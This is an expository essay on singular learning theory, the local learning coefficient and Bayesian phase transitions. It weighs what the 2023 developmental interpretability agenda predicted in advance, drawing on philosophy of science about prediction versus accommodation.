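# Singular learning theory and stages of neural network training: what was predicted in advance and what was found

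## What are singular learning theory, the local learning coefficient and developmental interpretability?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators from about 2001 onwards to describe Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number calculated for a single parameter setting. Roughly, it measures how much of the nearby parameter space performs almost as well as that setting. Developmental interpretability is an AI safety research programme that began in 2023. Its researchers track the LLC while a network trains, hoping to see when and how structure forms inside the network.

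The theorems of singular learning theory concern Bayesian inference, but engineers train large networks by a different method. So it matters whether researchers used the theory to predict anything about training before they observed it, or only to describe what they already knew. Judging that requires a few concepts, most of which can be explained with examples that have one or two parameters.

### Parameters, loss and two kinds of learning

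A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A complete setting of its d parameters is a point w in d-dimensional space. For each w, the network turns an input into probabilities for the possible outputs. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss at w measures how badly these probabilities fit the data. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct output, averaged over examples. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average over the n examples in a training set, and the population loss L(w) is the average over the whole distribution the data come from. The theory studies the geometry of L, which people often picture as a landscape, with the parameters as position and the loss as height.

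Engineers search this landscape by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps only one w at a time. They start from a random w, take a small batch of training examples, find the direction in which the loss on that batch falls most steeply, move w a short way in that direction, and repeat, often for many thousands of steps. The name SGD is also used loosely for the many refinements of the method used to train real networks.

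Bayesian learning keeps a probability distribution over all parameters w instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior φ(w), and after n examples Bayes' rule reweights each w by the probability it gave to the data. The resulting posterior is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)). A region of parameter space can hold a large share of the posterior because its best parameters fit very well, or because it contains a large volume of parameters that fit nearly as well as its best. The free energy formula quantifies this tradeoff between fit and volume, and the theory's account of learning in stages follows from it.

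Another difference is that the posterior evolves with the number of examples n, while SGD evolves with the number of steps. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is a leading figure in applying the theory to deep learning. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview from May 2024, he accepts that there is not yet a rigorous argument for applying conclusions about the posterior to SGD.

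### What makes a model singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if it meets two conditions. The first is identifiability, which means that different parameters give different predictions. The second is that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the average, over the data, of the product of the derivatives of log p(y|x, w) with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. Positive definiteness means that a small step away from w in any direction changes the predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) also applies the terms to single points, calling a model regular at w if the matrix is positive definite there and singular at w otherwise.

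Several standard theorems depend on both requirements. One of them states that, as data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model approaches a Gaussian centered on a single best parameter and steadily narrows. A singular model may have no single best parameter on which to center the Gaussian.

Neural networks are singular. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) illustrates this with the ReLU, a common building block that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For every α > 0, ReLU(x) = (1/α)·ReLU(αx), so multiplying the weights going into a unit by α and dividing the weights coming out of it by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues show that at every nontrivial setting of the weights, the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is not positive definite.

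An even smaller network, f(x) = a·b·x, shows more of the geometry. It has one hidden unit, two parameters and no ReLU. With Gaussian noise of unit variance, its Fisher matrix is the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), multiplied by the average of x². The determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 for all a and b, so the model is singular everywhere. If the true relation is y = x, every pair with ab = 1 is correct, and these pairs form a smooth curve. If the true relation is y = 0, every pair with ab = 0 is correct, and these pairs form a cross made of the two axes. At the centre of the cross, one can change either a or b and stay on it, but not both together. The centre is a singularity in the geometer's sense, a point where the set of best parameters stops being a smooth curve or surface.

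Degeneracy is the extent to which the parameters near a given point can change without changing the loss. The scaling symmetry of ReLU units produces some degeneracy in every ReLU network, but Murfet finds that part rather dull. He is more interested in how degeneracy varies from place to place. In the AXRP interview, he describes a loss landscape with ten parameters and three valleys. Near its floor, the lowest valley looks like a sum of ten squares, a somewhat higher one looks like a sum of nine, and the highest looks like a sum of eight. The highest valley fits the data worst but is the most degenerate, because two of its parameters can vary without changing the loss.

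### The local learning coefficient

The LLC makes "roomy" precise. Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss, and draw a small ball around it in which no point has lower loss. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks to zero, so does this volume (unless the loss is completely flat), and the question is how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. For small ε,

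V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is the local learning coefficient and m, a whole number, is the local multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out and λ is simply the exponent in a power law. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so that more nearly optimal parameters remain at any small tolerance.

λ is easy to calculate when there is only one parameter. If L = w², the points with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If L = w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the interval has length 0.02 for w² and 0.2 for w⁴. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 makes the interval for w² 100 times shorter, but the one for w⁴ only 10 times shorter.

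With two parameters and L = w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. More generally, if the loss looks like a sum of d squares, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Every regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 at its best parameter. Murfet's three valleys have coefficients of 5, 4.5 and 4.

The loss L = w₁²w₂² is, up to a constant, the loss of the network a·b·x when the truth is y = 0. With both parameters between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when w₁w₂ lies between −√ε and √ε, a region shaped like a cross with flared arms. For a fixed w₁, the values of w₂ in this region form an interval of length 2√ε/|w₁|, or of length 2 where that formula would exceed 2. Integrating these lengths over w₁ gives an area of 2ε^(1/2)·(log(1/ε) + 2). The power of ε is 1/2 and the logarithm appears to the first power, so λ = 1/2 and the multiplicity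 m = 2. Near a point on an arm away from the centre, the loss behaves like a single square with one free direction, which gives m = 1 but the same λ, so only the multiplicity distinguishes the crossing from such points.

Few losses are as simple as these. For the rest, Watanabe used resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates, from w to u, after which the loss (measured from its minimum) becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d), and the factor by which the change stretches or shrinks volumes becomes u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d), up to a smooth positive multiplier. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For w₁²w₂², no change is necessary. Both k's are 1 and both h's are 0, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, in agreement with the area. For w₁² + w₂², setting w₁ = u₁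 and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The volume factor is u₁, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The formula implies that λ is always a rational number. *Dead Directions* (2026) points out that nobody can carry out the resolution for the loss landscape of a typical network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near the trained network instead.

Murfet, Wei and colleagues read 2λ as an effective count of parameters, which need not be a whole number. For example, a parameter that enters the loss only through its fourth power counts as half a parameter. Lau, Furman and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a region of low loss when an already small error is halved. On that reading, a low LLC corresponds to a simple solution, and writers on the theory use "simple" and "complex" in this sense.

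However, the LLC measures simplicity relative to the model. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that blends two functions, f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the true function is f₁, the best parameter is w = 1, near which the loss is quadratic, so λ = 1/2. If the true function is f₂, the best parameter is w = 0, near which the loss behaves like w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. By this measure, the lookup table is much simpler than f₁. The example is artificial, as they say, but it shows that a low LLC does not guarantee a simple function in the everyday sense.

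### Why second derivatives are not enough

Deep learning researchers had discussed flat and sharp minima for decades before the LLC, usually measuring flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues at a minimum are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and an eigenvalue of zero means there is no curvature in that direction. The number of zero eigenvalues could therefore serve as a rough measure of degeneracy.

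The count works when every direction is either quadratic or perfectly flat. If d′ directions are quadratic and the others don't affect the loss, then λ = d′/2, which is half the rank of the Hessian. The count fails when a direction is flat to second order but not at higher orders. For example, the second derivative of w⁴ is 12w², which is zero at w = 0, as it is for a loss that doesn't depend on w. But a quartic direction adds 1/4 to the LLC, while an unused direction adds nothing. The following two-parameter losses, all with a minimum at the origin, show how much the Hessian leaves out.

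| Loss | Hessian at the origin | Half the rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² | one eigenvalue 2, one 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | one eigenvalue 2, one 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | all zeros | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | all zeros | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | all zeros | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Other summaries of the Hessian are no better. Degenerate directions add nothing to its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. The logarithm of its determinant, which appears in the classical approximation to the posterior, is minus infinity if any eigenvalue is zero. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) remark in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* that plots of random slices through a loss landscape also hide the degeneracy, because such slices almost always look quadratic.

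Unlike the Hessian, the LLC does not measure curvature, a difference that talk of "broad basins" tends to obscure. For a·w₁² + b·w₂² + c·w₃², with a, b and c positive, λ is 3/2 however small the three constants are; they affect only the constant in front of the power law. Lau, Furman and colleagues prove that no smooth and invertible change of coordinates alters the LLC. Such a change can alter curvature. In the network a·b·x, where a and b are now weights and the truth is y = x, the loss is proportional to (ab − 1)². If the constant of proportionality is 1, the trace of the Hessian is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the two settings compute the same function and the LLC is 1/2 at both.

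The usual measurements would not detect quartic directions or crossings, even if these were common in real networks and mattered for training. Nothing above shows that they are common or that they do matter.

### From Watanabe's book to a programme in AI safety

Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient, in its global form, in a 2001 paper and gave the full theory in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Neural networks were among his original motivations, although most of the exact results concerned other models, such as mixtures and matrix factorisations. In 2013 he published a criterion for choosing between statistical models that remains valid for singular ones, and statisticians have applied it and related quantities to problems far from AI, such as the spread of COVID-19. By 2020, when Murfet and colleagues wrote their paper as an invitation to the subject,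 specialists had understood for close to twenty years that neural networks are singular, but the theory had had little influence on deep learning.

The link with AI safety began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was interested in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), emailed Murfet to ask what the theory could contribute to it. By Murfet's account, he missed the first message and eventually replied that he thought the theory had nothing to offer. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment, and by mid-2023 he had sketched a way to study the growth of structure in a network by analogy with developmental biology. Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed the sketch further.

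A summit on singular learning theory and AI alignment ran from 19 June to 1 July 2023. According to Lin's (2023) announcement, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, the first week consisted of tutorials, which the Topos Institute streamed live, and the second of research talks. As the summit ended, its organisers published an agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Timaeus, the research organisation that took up the agenda, announced its founding in October 2023. Hoogland works there, as do several people who co-wrote the main experimental papers.

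Developmental interpretability is named in contrast to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs by taking it apart after training. The agenda proposes to explain a network by following the sudden changes that produced it, much as embryologists explain an adult organism by following its development. Researchers would detect when a network's structure changes during training, find which weights the change involves, and work out how it fits into what the network could already do. The hope for safety is that evaluators could use such a method to decide when and where to look, and that in the best case developers could step in, or abort the run, before a dangerous capability has formed. The agenda also includes the conjecture that most of the sudden changes people observe in training are phase transitions in the sense used in singular learning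 theory, which are abrupt moves of the posterior from one region of parameters to another.

### The induction head

The agenda's main motivating examples are two papers from 2022, one by Nelson Elhage and colleagues on a toy model and the other by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on induction heads. The second has become the standard example of sudden change in a language model.

Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the model has just read "Ada" again, the induction head attends to the token that followed "Ada" the first time and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position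 with the token just before it, so that the position of "Lovelace" is labelled "preceded by Ada". The induction head finds a position whose label matches the current token and copies the token at that position. This works for names that did not appear in the training data, and it is a simple case of in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a prompt to improve predictions about later text.

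Olsson and colleagues found that this circuit and the model's ability to learn in context appear together, within a short stretch of training. The loss curve shows only a slight bump at that point. Murfet said of similar bumps in his own group's experiments that interpreting them without other evidence would feel like "tea leaf reading". The LLC is attractive as a second curve to plot beside the loss because researchers can compute it without knowing beforehand which circuit to look for. But the induction head was already a known result when the agenda was written, so its sudden appearance cannot count as a prediction of the theory.

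## What does the theory say about stages of learning, and what does it rule out?

The agenda's conjecture takes its notion of a phase transition from Watanabe's free energy formula, a theorem about the Bayesian posterior. The formula estimates how much of the posterior lies in a region of parameter space from the loss and LLC at the region's best point and the number of examples n. One can use it to calculate the n at which one region should start to hold more of the posterior than another.

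### The free energy formula

Let W be a region of parameter space, such as a small ball around a local minimum w*. Bayes' rule gives W a weight equal to the integral of φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) over W. The free energy F(W) is minus the natural logarithm of that weight, so a lower free energy means a larger share of the posterior. A region whose free energy is lower than another's by 1 holds about 2.7 times as much of the posterior, and one whose free energy is lower by 10 holds about 22,000 times as much. For large n, the formula is

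F(W) = n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The first term is the total loss of the best parameter on all n examples. The second and third come from the volume law that defines the LLC. The factor exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) is close to its maximum where the loss exceeds its minimum by much less than 1/n, and negligible where the excess is much greater than 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−n·Lₙ(w*)) multiplied by V(1/n), the volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. Since V(1/n) ≈ c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), −log V(1/n) ≈ λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n − log c. As n grows, the tolerance 1/n shrinks, and a region with a high LLC loses volume faster.

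The remainder contains log c, which depends on the ordinary curvature of the valley. It also contains the prior's contribution and a random part that depends on which examples were drawn.

Lau and colleagues list the conditions for the local version of the theorem. The model must depend analytically on its parameters, the prior must be positive at w*, and w* must be at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. They also require "relatively finite variance", which has two parts. First, all the best parameters in the region must make the same predictions. Second, if r is the extra loss of some other parameter w on a single example, the average of r must be at least a fixed positive multiple of the average of r². These two requirements limit the effect of random variation in the data. If two equally good parameters made different predictions, the difference between their total losses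 on n random examples would typically grow like √n, which soon exceeds any multiple of log n.

The variance condition holds automatically when the region contains a parameter that reproduces the true distribution exactly. But a theory of stages is mostly about regions that the posterior later leaves for better ones, and those cannot contain such a parameter. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to networks that learn from rewards. There too, the corresponding condition has to be checked case by case at a degenerate local minimum that is not the global one.

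### When the posterior changes region

Suppose that region 1 has loss L₁ and coefficient λ₁ at its best point, and region 2 has L₂ and λ₂. Write ΔL = L₂ − L₁ and Δλ = λ₂ − λ₁. Ignoring the lower-order terms, and using the population loss in place of the training loss,

F₂ − F₁ ≈ n·ΔL + Δλ·log n.

Region 1 holds more of the posterior than region 2 while this difference is positive. The posterior moves to region 2 when the difference becomes negative as n grows. The difference is zero when n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL, and the value of n that solves this equation is the critical sample size.

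For example, if region 1 has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 5, and region 2 has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 50, then n/log n = 45/0.05 = 900, so n ≈ 8,100.

| n | Gain from lower loss, 0.05·n | Cost of higher LLC, 45·log n | F₂ − F₁ | Region 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 310.8 | +260.8 | almost 0 |
| 8,000 | 400 | 404.4 | +4.4 | 1% |
| 8,100 | 405 | 405.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 8,200 | 410 | 405.5 | −4.5 | 99% |
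| 10,000 | 500 | 414.5 | −85.5 | almost 100% |

The two free energies cross slowly, but the regions' shares of the posterior depend on them exponentially, so Region 2's share rises from 1% to 99% while the data set grows by only 2.5%. This is a Bayesian phase transition. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, describe the posterior at such a moment as a mixture of two separate regions with about half the weight in each. The parameters in between need never hold appreciable weight.

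The critical size varies somewhat from one data set to another. If the difference in loss between the two best parameters has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples, its total over 8,100 examples has a standard deviation of about 9, which is enough to shift the critical size by about 200 examples either way. Averaging over data sets removes this variation, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the averaged form of the theorem, with the population loss in the first term.

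A minor exception is that there is no crossing when the required ratio n/log n is below e (about 2.7), its minimum for n above 1. For example, if region 2 lowers the loss by 0.5 and raises the LLC by only 1, the required ratio is 2, so region 2 is favored from the start. The formula is unreliable at such small n anyway.

### Which transitions the leading terms exclude

At leading order, growing n can cause only transitions in which the loss falls and the LLC rises. For region 2 to replace region 1, the sum n·ΔL + Δλ·log n must turn from positive to negative, which requires a negative ΔL and a positive Δλ. If ΔL and Δλ have the same sign, the sum keeps that sign for every n above 1, so the same region is favored throughout. If region 2 has the higher loss and the lower LLC, it is favored at moderate n and region 1 is favored at larger n, which is the same transition with the labels exchanged.

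This is because n grows faster than log n. Raising the LLC by one adds as much free energy as raising the loss by (log n)/n, which is about 0.007 when n is 1,000 and about 0.000014 when n is a million. As n grows, differences in LLC therefore matter less relative to differences in loss, so the region with the lowest free energy can be replaced only by one with a higher LLC and a lower loss.

A higher LLC means less degeneracy, so the posterior moves from more degenerate regions to less degenerate ones. Hoogland and colleagues reverse this in one sentence, where they describe a sequence of moves between "increasingly degenerate neighborhoods", but in the same passage they correctly say that the loss decreases and the LLC increases.

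The argument requires minima to differ in degeneracy. If the loss looked like a sum of d squares near every minimum, every λ would be d/2, Δλ would be zero, and the region with the lowest loss would have the highest posterior probability at every n.

The restriction applies only to transitions caused by more data. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) describes transitions in which the posterior moves to a different region because a setting of the prior changes. Changing the distribution of the data can have a similar effect. Both changes alter the quantities being compared, so the LLC may rise or fall.

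### What the lower-order terms permit

The lower-order terms weaken the restriction. Treat them as a constant Δc, positive if they penalise region 2 and negative if they favour it, so that

F₂ − F₁ ≈ n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc.

Suppose that both regions contain parameters that compute the same function, so their losses are equal on any data set, and that region 2 has an LLC lower by 5 but a penalty of 40. Region 2's free energy minus region 1's is then 40 − 5·log n, which is zero when log n = 8, or n = e⁸ ≈ 3,000. Region 1 has the lower free energy below that size because of the penalty, and region 2 has it above that size because it is more degenerate. The result is a Bayesian phase transition in which the LLC falls, which the leading terms alone would rule out.

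A penalty of 40 could come from the prior. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) estimates the constant by assuming that its main part is the negative log of the prior density at the region's best parameter. For a Gaussian prior with unit variance, this is half the squared length of the parameter vector plus a constant shared by all regions. Region 2 would therefore have a penalty of 40 if the squared length of its best parameter were 80 greater than region 1's. In one of the paper's cases, a transition between two solutions of a very small network, including the constant raises the calculated critical size from about 327 to about 380.

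The constant usually matters less when the losses differ. In the earlier example, a penalty of 40 on region 2 delays the transition only from 8,100 to about 9,000 examples. An extra unit of multiplicity in region 2 would make the transition happen about 50 examples earlier. The next table shows which moves from region 1 to region 2 are possible, with and without the constant.

| Loss, from region 1 to region 2 | LLC | Leading terms only | With a constant added |
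|---|---|---|---|
| falls | rises | possible, provided −Δλ/ΔL exceeds e | a penalty on region 2 delays the move; a bonus hastens it or removes it |
| falls | falls or stays equal | excluded; region 2 always leads | possible if region 2 carries a large enough penalty |
| stays equal | falls | excluded; region 2 always leads | possible if region 2 carries a penalty |
| stays equal | rises | excluded; region 1 always leads | excluded |
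| rises | falls | excluded; only the reverse move is possible | possible for a time, after which the posterior returns to region 1 |
| rises | rises or stays equal | excluded; region 1 always leads | excluded |

In the fifth row, even the loss can rise. If region 2 has a loss higher by 0.001, an LLC lower by 5 and a penalty of 30, the posterior moves to region 2 at about 440 examples and returns to region 1 at about 19,000. It must return because the loss term eventually outgrows the other terms.

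This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Hoogland and colleagues say that lower-order terms may play a role in the competition between regions, and the estimated LLC did fall during some stages of their transformers' training. A large enough penalty can account for any such fall. But if the size of the penalty is chosen after the fall is observed, the formula could have fit a rise equally well, so it did not predict the direction of the change. The fall would support the theory only if someone had calculated the penalty independently, from the prior and the weights, and found it large enough.

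However, a constant can explain only some falls in the LLC, since it does not grow with n. If the LLC falls at a transition while the loss falls or stays equal, the penalty must equal |Δλ|·log n + n·|ΔL|. With a million examples and an LLC that falls by 5, the penalty is about 69 if the loss stays equal, but about 10,069 if the loss also falls by 0.01. A constant is therefore a plausible explanation for a falling LLC when the loss hardly changes or the data set is small, but much less plausible when the loss improves noticeably on a large data set.

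### What follows from the theorem and what does not

If the formula is already accurate at the finite n where a transition occurs, and the constants are small, the loss must fall and the LLC must rise at that transition. The theorem doesn't guarantee this accuracy, because it describes the limit of large n, where the posterior has already settled in the region with the lowest loss and every transition is over. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this tension and say that theory alone may not be able to resolve it for a given system. Elliott and colleagues also treat it as an empirical question.

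With three or more regions, the formula also determines the order in which the posterior moves between them. If the earlier example had an intermediate region with an LLC of 20 and a loss of 0.47, the posterior would move from region 1 to the intermediate region at about 4,200 examples, and then to region 2 at about 14,400. If the intermediate region's loss were 0.49 instead, the posterior would never settle there, because the intermediate region would overtake region 1 only at about 14,400 examples, and region 2 would already have done so by 8,100.

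Chen and colleagues show that, when the constants are equal, the loss must fall by less per unit of LLC at each transition than at the one before. In the version with two transitions, the reduction per unit is 0.002 at the first and 0.0007 at the second. The successive regions therefore lie on a curve that falls less and less steeply when the LLC is plotted on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical. This requirement is stricter than a falling loss and a rising LLC, and a researcher could check it by measuring both quantities for every region.

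They also distinguish a change in the ranking of two regions from a change in which region ranks first. In the version with the poor intermediate region, region 2 overtakes that region at about 6,600 examples, but the posterior as a whole barely changes because region 1 still holds nearly all of it.

The theorem does not determine the number of stages. That number depends on how many regions the loss landscape contains and on their losses and coefficients, which the formula takes as inputs. If one region leads at every relevant n, there are no transitions. A landscape may also have so many closely spaced regions that the transitions blur into one gradual change.

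The theorem also does not give the time of a transition in SGD, because the critical size is a number of examples, not steps. Elliott and colleagues suggest counting all the examples the optimiser has used, but they derive only qualitative predictions from the comparison. They predict plateaus separated by sudden improvements, with the LLC rising at each improvement. Lee and colleagues similarly treat Bayesian learning as an idealised model of the optimiser and its consequences as something experiments must check.

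Finally, the formula compares regions only by their loss, LLC and lower-order terms, not by what the network computes. A region containing an induction head would take over at the same n as a region containing any other circuit with the same values, so the formula cannot be used to predict that an induction head will form rather than something else.

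## What counts as a prediction made in advance, and what was said in 2023?

A match between the free energy formula and a training run is better evidence if nobody could have chosen the formula's constants to fit that run. Philosophers of science have debated the general issue since the nineteenth century. Originally, they said a theory predicted a result if nobody had observed it when the theory was constructed, and accommodated it if it was already known. Some have since replaced timing with other criteria.

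### Why predictions may count for more

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, calls the view that a theory gains more support from evidence discovered after it was proposed than from evidence already known at the time the "predictivist thesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts his main example, about 100 coin tosses. One person watches the first 99 tosses, writes down the results, which look random, and guesses that the last will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The lists and the evidence are identical, but the second person's guess about the last toss seems to deserve far more trust.

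Maher argues that her success is evidence of a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one person in a billion could predict tosses, she would be much more likely to be one of them than to have been lucky. The first person's list is no evidence of such an ability, because anyone can copy down results.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. The two people's guesses about the last toss then deserve about equal trust. Lange concludes that prediction as such makes no difference. The second person's success matters in the original case because it suggests that an apparently random sequence has a pattern, which everyone can already see in the alternating case.

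Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. He thought the members of a programme protect a "hard core" of claims by adjusting a belt of auxiliary assumptions when the evidence goes against them. The programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if such predictions turn out to be true. In developmental interpretability, the free energy formula would belong to the core, and assumptions about its lower-order terms or about the resemblance between SGD and Bayesian learning would belong to the belt. Lakatos would accept changing one of these assumptions to explain an awkward result if the change also led to new predictions.

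Lakatos counted a fact as novel if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. Elie Zahar objected in 1973 that this gives too much importance to dates. When Einstein developed general relativity, astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Zahar still counted this fact as novel because Einstein did not use it to construct his theory.

John Worrall developed a similar idea using free parameters. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the fringes the light forms after passing through two slits. These fringes support the calculated wavelength only if there are independent reasons to accept the wave theory, and they do not support the wave theory itself. If the same wavelength then gives the correct pattern for a single slit, that pattern does support the wave theory, because nobody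 needed it to set the wavelength. Similarly, if a researcher sets a constant in the free energy formula to explain one training run, the theory gains support only when that constant also explains a different run. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall explicitly denies that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), argue that accommodation is a problem because it risks overfitting. Data contain noise, so a theory that fits them too closely has probably fitted some of the noise and will do worse on new data. Hirotugu Akaike's score for a statistical model corrects for this by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. Hitchcock and Sober imagine that Annie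 Accommodator builds a theory from a complete data set, while Penny Predictor builds one from the first part and accurately predicts the rest. If outsiders can calculate both theories' scores, it doesn't matter who saw which data. If they can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

### The case that timing is irrelevant

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes pointed out that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason strengthens the hypothesis regardless of when it was proposed.

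Colin Howson made the argument more exact. Suppose that two theories start out equally probable, and that one predicts a result while the other has a free parameter that someone must set to match it. Setting the parameter makes the second theory more specific, so the resulting version cannot have been more probable beforehand than the original, and was probably less so. This difference in prior probability can explain why the first theory ends up more probable, without reference to when the result became known.

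Deborah Mayo argues that a hypothesis gains support by passing a test it would probably have failed if it were false, and that some accommodations meet this standard. In one example, a teacher calculates a class's average test score from all the students' scores. The result fits the data by construction, but it could hardly be false. She contrasts this with a survey that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations would probably appear by chance, so picking them out afterwards would give little support to a hypothesis based on them. The same problem could arise if a researcher measures many properties of a network and reports only those that change along with the LLC.

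Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodation is better than prediction in one respect, because scientists who fit a theory to existing data have less reason to manipulate or invent those data than scientists who need a prediction to succeed.

Most opponents of predictivism can accept the weaker claim that a successful prediction may tell outsiders something about a theory that they can't check directly. This matters in deep learning, where experimenters make many choices that readers can't fully reconstruct. To estimate the LLC, for example, experimenters must choose how much noise to add while sampling nearby parameters and how strongly to keep the samples close to the trained network. Readers may not know how many settings they tried. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field* (2013), discuss a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted data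 that she already had. She seems to be claiming more support for her theory than it has, which would be hard to explain if the distinction between predicting data and accounting for known data were worthless.

### Three grades of evidence

The claims made for singular learning theory fall into three grades, which differ in what an outsider can verify about the order of events.

An announced prediction is one that somebody published before running the test. For example, an astronomer might write in January that an eclipse will begin at 10:42 on a certain day in June.

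A derived prediction follows from the theory but was published together with its test, so outsiders can't check which came first. For example, an astronomer might publish in July both a calculation from the orbits of the Earth and Moon that puts the start of the June eclipse at 10:42 and her observation that it began then. Readers can check the calculation, but not whether she first calculated 10:50, watched the eclipse, and then went back to look for a mistake.

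An accommodation is an explanation of a result that was already known. If an astronomer reads about the June eclipse in a newspaper and then shows how the orbits explain its timing, he has accommodated it.

Besides these grades, the strength of the evidence depends on whether anyone used the result to set a free parameter, and whether the prediction was specific enough for some possible result to refute it. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit was an accommodation by this standard, but it was impressive because he had no parameter to adjust. Predicting that an eclipse will happen some time this century is nearly worthless as evidence because the prediction is so unspecific.

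### The agenda of 12 July 2023

Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden posted *Towards Developmental Interpretability* on 12 July 2023. They argued that the geometry of the loss landscape causes both sudden changes in SGD training and phase transitions of the posterior. They conjectured that most of the phenomena then called phase transitions in training are "genuine phase transitions in the sense of SLT" (singular learning theory). They also acknowledged that the scientific status of phase transitions in training was unclear. They compared a single SGD run to an individual particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition.

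The 2023 conjecture is bold but difficult to test as written. The four researchers gave examples, including the formation of induction heads and the way the program AlphaZero learned chess concepts. But they gave no criterion for deciding whether a change in a particular SGD run was genuine in their sense. They also did not say whether the LLC should rise or fall, although the leading terms of the free energy formula allow only a rise.

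They did say that two quantities from the theory, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation, could detect transitions. The singular fluctuation measures how much the fit to individual examples varies across the posterior. This prediction was made in advance, but it is weak because a rise or fall of any size in the LLC while an induction head formed would have agreed with it. An LLC that stayed constant would have counted against it.

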